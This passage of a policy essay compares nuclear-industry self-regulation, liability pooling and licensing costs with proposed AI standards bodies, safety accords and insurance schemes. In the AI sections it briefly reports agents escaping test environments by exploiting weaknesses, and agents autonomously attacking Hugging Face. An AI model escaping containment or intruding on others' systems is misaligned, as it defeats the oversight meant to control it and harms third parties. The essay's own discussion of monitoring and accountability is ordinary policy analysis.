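INPO gives each plant an overall grade. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO from the inside for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives one another's grades, company by company. A poor grade was embarrassing and bad for business. Ellis lists insurance rates among the pressures on a weak plant, and Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

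The grades and reviews are confidential. Plant staff are more likely to admit mistakes if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but the public can't check whether INPO is doing its job. A campaign group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, but in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them.

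Training is one area where INPO does part of the NRC's work. Plants must have sound training programs, and the NRC relies on a board that INPO supports to accredit those programs every six years. Three of the five members who decide each case must come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC reviews the process annually.

### Peach Bottom and the regulator behind INPO

INPO's limits became clear at Peach Bottom, the plant that the NRC closed in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on the job. INPO had known for years that the plant was badly run. According to Rees, it had repeatedly criticized the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but the company had done little in response. Confidential criticism and embarrassment in front of other chief executives weren't enough to make the company fix the problems.

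The NRC's order left the company losing money every day and needing to convince others that it had reformed. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a scathing assessment that blamed its senior management as well as the control-room crews. The company's president and its chief executive left soon afterward, and the plant didn't restart until 1989.

Neither the NRC nor INPO would have done as well alone. The NRC had the power to close the plant but little experience of telling a board of directors that its executives were the problem. INPO could make that judgment with authority, though the company listened only after the NRC had acted.

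### How much INPO improved safety

Reactors run better than they did in the early 1980s. Ellis's figures show that between then and recent years, the typical plant's output rose from 63% to 92% of its maximum, automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modeled INPO's influence and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

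It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so researchers have no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC was also tightening its rules and posting resident inspectors in the same years. Even Devanney, who considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the rise in output during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity.

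The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence that self-policing works than it seems. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979. If each had only just met the NRC's benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of no accident would still have been about 64%. INPO was also reviewing Davis-Besse throughout the years when acid was eating through the reactor lid. The best evidence is the fall in shutdowns, which happen often enough to count and can lead to accidents.

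Utilities that followed INPO's advice often made more money because it helped them avoid shutdowns, an advantage that other self-regulators may lack. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors that might one day cause more damage than they could pay for. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit their liability and guarantee victims some compensation. The system now works in four steps:

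1. The operator's insurance pays for damage to the public even if a supplier was at fault. After a serious release of radiation, the operator gives up most of the usual legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.
2. The operator must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it.
3. If that runs out, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor. No owner has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year.
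4. Liability stops there. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider what else to do, but it hasn't committed any particular sum.

With 94 reactors, the cap comes to

$0.5 billion + 94 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.1 billion

A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Reddy, in a blog essay on insurance and AI, argues that these shared payments gave each operator a stake in the others' safety and helped bring about INPO. Devanney calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, makes a similar point about the whole industry.

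The money probably mattered less at the start than Reddy and Devanney suggest. When utilities founded INPO, an owner's maximum payment after someone else's accident was only $5 million per reactor, and Congress didn't raise it to $63 million until 1988. No owner has ever had to make such a payment, because the claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million and ordinary insurance covered them. The utilities had more to fear from the public and from the NRC, which stopped issuing operating licenses to anybody for about a year after the accident. That fear gave them a common interest, and shared insurance reinforced it.

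### Reactor startups that haven't joined

New reactor companies are testing how far that common interest extends. In April 2026 Camacho looked at nine companies in an Energy Department program for advanced reactors and found only one, Natura Resources, in INPO's program for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join. Three others said they might join but made no commitment, and the other four either didn't answer the question or didn't reply. None refused outright. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors.

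Some of the reactor developers' reasons also apply to AI companies. The developers compete with one another for investors and customers, and they want to protect their designs. INPO has had to negotiate nondisclosure agreements before some of them would talk to it. Most have never run a reactor, so they haven't seen the savings that persuaded older utilities.

Price-Anderson also gives many startups less reason to join. Only reactors of at least 100 megawatts take part in the shared payments, and many of the startups' designs are smaller. The big utilities would not have to help pay for an accident at one of these smaller reactors, and the startup would not have to help pay for an accident elsewhere. The public may not distinguish between small and large reactors, and Place worries that a serious accident at any plant would hurt the whole industry.

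The NRC is planning fewer inspections, and Nieh has defended this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable for utilities that INPO has reviewed for decades, but it doesn't apply to companies that haven't joined INPO.

### The AI industry's plans

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should learn from the nuclear industry's success in regulating itself. He thinks the largest companies increasingly see that they are hostages of one another. He considers government regulation essential, but asks whether the companies can act before they lose their credibility and face legal penalties over an incident such as the shutdown of an electricity grid.

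In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

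Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight of the body. The Trump administration considered a similar plan in July (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*), but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the White House. The companies then went ahead without the government.

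On September 29 President Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each agreed to four layers of control:

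- monitoring of its models' abilities and behavior during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

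Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. This objection is serious because an auditor hired to check a narrow list of controls could approve all of them even if the main danger lay outside that list.

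The Dumfries House Principles are looser still. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced them on December 4. They came out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September, and participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and other companies contributed to them. The principles call for caution in developing the most advanced AI and for human accountability. The foundation says they don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to judge them as one.

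| | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority (planned) | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Every US nuclear utility | Brokers who deal with the public, by law | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Six companies |
| Who checks the members | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA's examiners | Probably auditors it has certified | An auditor each company hires |
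| Government agency behind it | The NRC | The Securities and Exchange Commission | None | None with a power to enforce it |
| What happens to a bad performer | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs, possible action by the NRC | Fines or expulsion from the business | Not yet settled | No stated penalty |

As the table shows, the planned authority would copy FINRA without the two features that give FINRA its power. Brokers must belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that such bodies should have only a narrow role, even with that backing.

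### Whether INPO's conditions exist in AI

In his presentation, Ellis asks why INPO works and why nobody can replicate it. He lists several things that other industries lack, including a single event that transformed the business, limited competition, nearly identical technology and few trade secrets. He notes that medicine, oil refining and offshore drilling had considered the idea. A presidential commission recommended it to the oil industry after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. The industry responded by putting its new safety center inside its lobbying organization, whereas INPO does not lobby.

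An incident at one AI company affects the others to some extent, because it makes regulation of them all more likely. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's. But the attack on Hugging Face did not stop any of OpenAI's rivals from selling their models, whereas the Three Mile Island accident held up reactor licenses across the country. When OpenAI paused training in September, its competitors could use the time to catch up.

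In describing the hostages, Bhardwaj writes that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, had a reason to restrain a careless peer, since they gained nothing by being careless too. AI companies under that pressure might all benefit from a binding rule, but each would be tempted to break a voluntary one.

Competition also makes peer review harder. An engineer from Duke Power could inspect a plant in Illinois without learning anything that would help Duke win customers, because utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories. But a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn very valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors who won't return to jobs at rival companies. Small organizations such as METR already have such people, but far too few to review every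 frontier developer continuously.

The technology is more favorable to self-policing. Companies train their frontier models in broadly similar ways, and their agents have escaped from test environments by exploiting similar weaknesses, so a warning from one company is likely to be useful to the others. To share a warning, a company usually has to explain how the containment failed, but it need not reveal how it trained the model. From its first week, an AI standards body could pass on the kind of lesson that Three Mile Island's operators could have learned from Davis-Besse.

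Some safety work is also profitable for AI companies. Customers don't want agents that ignore instructions or break into other people's computers, so work on those problems improves the product. Companies have less commercial reason to refuse dangerous biology questions, because some refusals will annoy legitimate scientists, and the people the refusals protect aren't paying for the service.

The largest gap is that AI companies have no regulator they fear. No American agency can shut down an AI developer's operations as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, although the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Joint Commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Peach Bottom is good evidence for that view, because INPO couldn't make the plant's operator change even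 with experienced inspectors, frank reports and the attention of every chief executive in the industry.

A nuclear utility needs insurance to keep its license, so it can't ignore what insurers think of the findings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Insurers don't yet have that influence over AI companies, because nothing comparable forces an AI company to buy coverage for a catastrophe.

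### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking American law, even if they have a good reason. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

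The plaintiffs will probably need more than those statements, because executives may share an opinion in public without agreeing to act on it together. But if a private body told its members when they could release a model, its rules would be such an agreement, and safety might not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because the law doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

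Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, which can help customers, than of limits on output. A body that specified how to test a model and report an incident would face fairly little legal risk if each company still decided for itself when to release its models. The risk would be greater if only the largest companies could afford to meet the body's standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Devanney makes a milder charge against INPO, that the big utilities control it and aren't inclined to welcome new competitors.

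Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance should be enough for sharing incidents and agreeing on tests. An industry-wide pause would be safer under a government order, since companies that obey a regulator aren't conspiring with one another. A licensing agency could therefore order a pause that the companies couldn't safely arrange by themselves.

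### Liability for AI, and insurance to pay for it

Liability could give AI companies a reason to be careful without any agreement among them. Nobody knows how much they would owe. Anthropic warned investors in September of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even if its agents acted autonomously.

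Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to settle the question much as Price-Anderson did. After a "critical AI occurrence", Trout's term for an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, the developer alone would be liable, up to a limit and without proof of negligence. Developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter regulation, because one disaster could cost them so much. American Nuclear Insurers already sends its own engineers to inspect reactors, as Reddy notes.

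Making one company solely liable for accidents suits reactors better than AI. A utility's customers can't cause a meltdown, but a hospital can cause an accident by giving an AI agent too much access to its computers. The hospital would have less reason to be careful if the developer always paid. The insurer of an open-weight model would also have no way to monitor the people running copies of it.

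Kierans and colleagues put more weight on documentation. They want developers to record how they deal with risks and a federal body to certify those practices, with a cap on liability as an incentive to take part. Price-Anderson is a loose precedent, because owners of large reactors must join. They also note that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm done by outsiders if it failed to take adequate security measures, which is a firmer precedent. An AI company that left its weights poorly guarded could likewise be liable for what a thief did with them.

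They also argue that voluntary standards can acquire legal force. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unfit because it lacked a working radio receiver, although most tugboats didn't carry one. Receivers were cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. A court might similarly decide that a reasonable AI developer hires an independent auditor, particularly if six of the leading companies have promised to. The Joint Commitment could then matter in a lawsuit even though no agency enforces it.

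Causation would still be hard to prove for some harms. OpenAI's records show what its agents did to Hugging Face. But if someone used a chatbot's advice as one of many steps toward a biological weapon, a court would struggle to determine how much the advice contributed. Reddy suggests requiring developers to keep better records and creating a legal presumption of causation in certain cases, which would move the burden of proof to the developer.

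An AI pool modeled on the nuclear one would also have far fewer members. Nuclear owners spread a loss over 94 reactors, but if six AI companies shared a $16.1 billion loss equally, each would pay about $2.7 billion. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another and to keep out risky newcomers. A single nuclear accident rarely damages plants elsewhere, whereas AI companies' models may share a flaw, so several members could face claims at once.

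The oldest objection to Price-Anderson is that the cap subsidizes risk, because somebody else bears any damage above it. That excess could be large. Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, although part of that is for dismantling the plant. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cap was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of its electricity. The figure is small because the office considered a very large accident very unlikely.

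For AI the effect could be much bigger. Take the earlier illustration of a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and suppose the developer could halve that chance by spending $100 million. The expected benefit to society would be $500 million. With liability capped at $16 billion, the developer's own expected saving would be

(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $16 billion = $8 million

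A developer that cared only about money would not make the improvement. Removing the cap would change that only if the company had enough to lose. Without a cap, a company worth $500 billion would save $250 million by making the improvement, so it would pay for it. One worth $50 billion would save only $25 million and would not pay for it, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose even without a cap. A cap copied from nuclear power would therefore weaken incentives most at the richest AI companies and much less at small ones.

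Trout offers an answer in a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). The government would cover the losses that private insurers can't and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, so a safer company would pay less. In the same illustration, the fee for the damage above the cap would be about $984 million, but it would be under $1 million if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million. Trout would have experts, including the developers, estimate the risk under a scoring system that rewards honest answers. Honest experts can still disagree by a factor of 1,000, and then the fee would depend mostly on which experts the government asked.

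Compulsory insurance is more likely to work for smaller and more frequent harms, such as intrusions by AI agents. Insurers could learn from the claims, victims could usually show who was responsible, and money would repair most of the damage. Insurers would also have a reason to ask whether a developer's monitoring and halt systems worked. Someone would still have to make developers buy the coverage, as the NRC does for reactors by making insurance a condition of the license.

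## How far licensing caused the stagnation of US nuclear power

Opponents of licensing cite nuclear power as evidence against premise 5, that delay does less harm than it prevents. American utilities stopped ordering reactors for several reasons, and regulation explains some parts of the decline much better than others.

### Orders, completions, time and cost

"Stagnation" can refer to how many reactors utilities order, how many they finish, how long construction takes or what it costs. Orders collapsed first. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts 259 orders between 1953 and 2003, 217 of them in the nine years from 1966 to 1974. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973, then fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975, and there were none from 1979 to 2003. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259.

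Completions declined much later, because reactors ordered in the boom were still under construction. Of the 132 reactors that had received a full-power license by 2003, 51 received it in 1980 or later. The number of operable reactors peaked at 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from 4.5% in 1973 to about 20% in the early 1990s. After 1996 no new reactor entered service until 2016, when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) finished Watts Bar 2, decades after suspending work on it. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia followed in 2023 and 2024.

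Construction time and cost rose throughout the boom. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) examined 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. It reports overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction.

| Work began | Estimated cost at the start (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Actual cost (1982 dollars per kilowatt) | Estimated months | Actual months |
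|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

The real cost of nuclear plants, including financing, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the first group to about $3,100 for plants begun in 1974–75. Three-quarters of that increase came from using more land, labor, materials and equipment. Utilities also kept underestimating costs, and plants begun in 1974–75 cost nearly four times the original estimate. Eight plants in the last two groups were only about 90% complete, so their final costs may have been higher.

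### Orders fell before the NRC opened

The NRC opened in January 1975. By then annual orders for reactors had fallen by a third from their peak, and utilities had cancelled 16. By the end of 1978, three months before the accident at Three Mile Island, they had cancelled 53, and new orders had almost stopped. So neither the creation of the NRC nor the accident started the decline.

That doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the NRC inherited its rules from the AEC. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites figures from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff showing that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Longstreth and colleagues write that a federal appeals court also required the AEC to review each reactor's environmental effects, which added about two years to the decisions then pending.

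The timing of reactor orders is also hard for critics of the regulators to explain. Utilities placed their record orders in 1972 and 1973, after the wait for a construction permit had nearly tripled and the court had lengthened it further. They may not yet have understood what the new rules would cost them, as their poor estimates suggest. Even so, slow permits alone had not deterred them, so something else must have changed around 1974.

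### Demand and money

The outlook for electricity demand changed most abruptly. The 1973 oil embargo raised electricity prices and slowed the economy. Before the embargo, utilities expected peak demand to grow by 7% or more a year, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). By 1982, the regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%.

Over ten years, growth of 7% a year raises electricity demand by 97%, while growth of 3% raises it by 34%. A utility that lowered its forecast from 7% to 3% therefore needed about a third of the extra capacity it had planned. Many of the reactors ordered in 1973 would have had no customers for their electricity, however cheap they were to build.

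This calculation somewhat overstates the role of demand. Expensive new reactors helped push up electricity prices and so slowed demand, and some utilities could have used new reactors to replace plants that burned expensive oil. But TVA's experience shows how much demand mattered. As a federally owned utility, TVA had little trouble raising money, yet in 1984 it abandoned two reactors at Yellow Creek that were about 30% complete, citing lower demand and much higher construction costs, according to Power Magazine.

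Private utilities had more trouble with financing. They paid for a reactor years before it earned anything, and state commissions were slow to let them raise their prices. This price regulation was separate from nuclear safety regulation and the NRC. High inflation weakens the case for blaming interest rates in the 1970s. The real rate on construction loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates hurt utilities most after 1981, when plants begun in the mid-1970s were still unfinished.

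Researchers for the same 1983 study looked up or asked for the reasons behind 100 cancellations between 1972 and 1982. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of them, trouble with financing to 44, regulation to 37 and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage to 18. Utilities often gave more than one reason, and they never gave changing regulation as the only one. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, had listed much the same causes, along with shortages of materials and skilled workers.

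The study does not show that regulation caused 37% of the cancellations. It warns that the number of mentions is an imprecise guide to importance. A safety rule that made a reactor more expensive might appear under "financing" rather than "regulation". Utilities also had a reason to blame outside events, because state commissions were deciding whether customers or shareholders would pay for the abandoned plants.

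Over the same period utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, with a combined capacity about a fifth that of the cancelled reactors. Slower growth in demand explains why utilities cut their plans, but not why they cut nuclear power so heavily. Reactors took longer to build, cost more and had less predictable final costs, and regulation contributed to all three. By 1982 government forecasters expected new reactors to be significantly cheaper than coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

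### What made reactors expensive

In the 1986 analysis of 75 plants, the government's statisticians found no good way to count rules, so they used the date construction began to measure the effect of regulation, since later plants faced more rules from the outset. With other factors held constant, including how long construction took, costs were 9% higher for each year later that construction began. That compounds to a doubling over eight years, while actual costs nearly quadrupled. Starting later would therefore explain about half of the rise, if a quadrupling is counted as two doublings.

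That half doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone, though, because the starting date also reflects anything else that changed from year to year. Growing experience may have lowered costs and hidden part of the effect of the rules, while other trends may have made that effect look larger.

Plants that took longer to build also used more labor and materials. A 1% longer construction period was associated with a 1.2% higher overnight cost. Rule changes or bad scheduling could have caused both the delays and the extra work, and the statistical analysis couldn't distinguish between these causes.

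They did find that utilities that managed construction themselves built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager, and also got better with practice. More capable utilities may have been more likely to manage their own projects, so hiring an outside manager didn't necessarily cause the whole difference. But both groups answered to the same regulator, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that federal rules determined the price. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) similarly concluded that no utility would seriously consider a new reactor, although some existing ones produced reliable, cheap electricity.

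The most detailed modern study is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). It compared the costs of 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. Safety rules added to these costs by requiring more analysis, paperwork and rework, but indirect costs also include the salaries of supervisors on badly organized sites. The study doesn't separate the two, so the 72% doesn't measure the cost of regulation, though some people treat it that way.

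The researchers also estimated that interference from inspectors and other safety staff caused about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017. They based this partly on engineering judgment about why workers had become less productive. The containment building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the 30% can't simply be applied to whole reactors.

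Nuclear construction also involved plenty of waste that no safety rule required. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and more than a quarter of the lost time came from missing tools and materials. But productivity fell five or six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally, and ordinary mismanagement doesn't explain very well why it dropped sharply just after Three Mile Island.

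### Rules that changed during construction

After the accident, the NRC paused operating licenses and imposed new requirements on partly built plants. Workers sometimes had to tear out and rebuild finished parts. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from a construction permit to an operating license. The second took about 13, from 1974 to 1987.

A 2016 study of reactor costs by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus can be used to compare plants finished before and after the Three Mile Island accident. By Pielke's account, reactors under construction at the time of the accident, in March 1979, had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier and took 2.2 times as long to build. Because overnight cost excludes interest, he attributes the cost difference to redesign and rework.

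The Three Mile Island accident surely caused some of the cost difference, but the factor of 2.8 overstates its effect. Costs were already rising fast. According to the Cato Institute, they rose by 190% among 48 reactors that utilities began after 1966 and finished before the accident. The comparison also has a selection problem, because projects already running late for other reasons were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979. One reactor in the later group, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive plants cost nearly $11,000.

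The best-supported criticism of nuclear regulation is still that the rules kept changing. Longer construction gave regulators more time to change the requirements, which also explains why longer projects cost so much more.

### The price of a review

A company also pays for the review itself. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a 50-megawatt design, and the NRC granted it in January 2023. The company says preparing the application cost more than $500 million. Applicants spend far more on tests and analyses than on NRC fees, according to the National Academies, and a responsible developer would have paid for some of that work even without a regulator.

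This cost is modest for a large program. NuScale's certified design allowed for a plant of 12 modules, or 600 megawatts. The $500 million would add about $830 per kilowatt if the company sold one such plant, and about $83 if it sold ten. But a startup has to raise the money years before it has anything to sell, so an expensive review can discourage new companies and new designs even if it adds little to the price of electricity.

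NuScale also had NRC approval for a reactor design, but its first planned plant was never built. In November 2023 the company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the project after its expected electricity price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The project also still needed a further NRC approval because it had switched to a more powerful module.

### France, South Korea and the level of safety

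Strict safety standards can raise costs even if they never change and the agency reviews every application quickly. Requiring an extra emergency pump, for example, makes a plant more expensive. The pump may be worth the money if it prevents an accident, so a higher cost alone doesn't show that a standard is too strict.

Costs in other countries offer a rough test of whether strict standards must make reactors ever more expensive. Lovering and her coauthors collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the paper, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. The institute, where two of the three authors worked, advocates nuclear power.

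France built a series of nearly identical 900-megawatt reactors in the late 1970s and early 1980s, usually in 65 to 90 months each. Costs rose only modestly within the series and increased more when the country moved to more complex designs. In South Korea, costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars for the first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for two begun in 1997. The most recent South Korean reactors in the data cost somewhat more, about $1,760 to $2,060.

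In both countries, one state-controlled utility repeatedly built the same design. In the United States, many utilities bought from four competing manufacturers, and even plants with the same type of reactor differed in other ways. Standardization is therefore a plausible reason for the lower costs, but so are steady orders and experienced crews.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler soon objected, in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), that overnight cost leaves out interest, so it understates the cost of long delays. They calculate that France's reactors cost €106 billion with interest and some omitted engineering work, compared with €73 billion in the study. The South Korean figures came from the utility that built the plants, and no independent auditor had checked them. The critics argue that without those figures, the study mostly shows costs rising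 from the 1970s onward.

Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues add, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, that the study gives the number of Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28, and may include some that weren't finished. They prefer their own data on 180 reactors in seven countries. More than 97% of those reactors ran over budget, and the average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and similar plants. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used data from seven countries and also found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s.

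The critics are right about interest and the Korean accounts. Their evidence suggests that large reactors are hard to build on budget under any regulator, but it doesn't explain why American costs rose so much faster than French ones. Even if France's true total was 45% higher than the study assumed, that difference is much smaller than the near-quadrupling of American costs in eight years.

The comparison is less informative about safety standards, because nobody in this debate measured how strict the French and Korean regulators were. Low costs could reflect looser rules. In 2012 South Korea discovered that suppliers had falsified safety certificates for reactor parts, which casts doubt on its oversight at the time. But the NRC certified a version of South Korea's newest large design in 2019, so a design that Korean crews had built fairly cheaply could meet American standards, at least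 on paper and with some changes. The French and Korean cases make it unlikely that strict regulation must cause American-style cost escalation, but they don't show that strict regulation adds no cost.

### Vogtle and the reactors nobody built

A second wave of interest in the 2000s is a better test of whether the license itself was the obstacle. By the end of 2011 the NRC had received 18 applications for combined licenses, covering 28 reactors, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Energy*. It licensed 14 of those reactors. Companies began building only four, two at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. They abandoned the two Summer reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

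So the owners of ten reactors had permission to build and chose not to use it. Cheap natural gas was a major reason. Fracking brought large new supplies onto the market, and Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* describes cheap gas as a big challenge for any new reactor. Gas helps explain why the revival failed, though it can't explain the collapse of the 1970s. Demand for electricity was also growing slowly. Someone who blames regulation could reply that safety requirements had already made the reactors too expensive to compete, which the licenses don't disprove.

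Vogtle shows what went wrong in construction. Its estimated cost rose from $14 billion to about $35 billion, and its overnight cost was roughly $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars. A 2024 Energy Department report, which Pielke summarizes, attributes the problems to unfinished engineering at the start, late deliveries of prefabricated sections, an inexperienced workforce and repeated rework. In some categories, 40 to 80% of components failed their tests. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and Summer placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

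Nuclear quality rules made each of those mistakes more expensive to fix, and the builders needed NRC approval for some design changes. But the project also began with an incomplete design and suppliers who had little recent practice. The second reactor cost less than the first, which is consistent with inexperience being a large part of the problem. The 30-year gap in construction, which resulted from high costs, had therefore also become a cause of them.

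### How much of the stagnation to assign to regulation

No study supports a single percentage. The evidence does rule out some of the simpler answers, and the share depends on the measure.

Regulation was probably a secondary cause of the sudden fall in reactor orders in 1974 and 1975. Utilities had ordered reactors in record numbers despite slow permits, and they stopped when demand forecasts and their finances worsened. Regulation played a larger part in their decision to cancel many reactors but few coal plants, because it had made the final cost of a reactor hard to predict.

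Regulation accounts for more of the rise in construction time and cost through the 1980s. Productivity fell sharply after Three Mile Island and much finished work had to be redone, so a negligible share isn't credible. Utilities under the same rules paid very different prices, though, which means regulation can't credibly explain nearly all of the rise. Based on the statistical result for starting dates, the rules in force at the outset could explain up to half of the increase in overnight cost, and later rule changes would add to that. But no one has separated either effect from other changes at the time.

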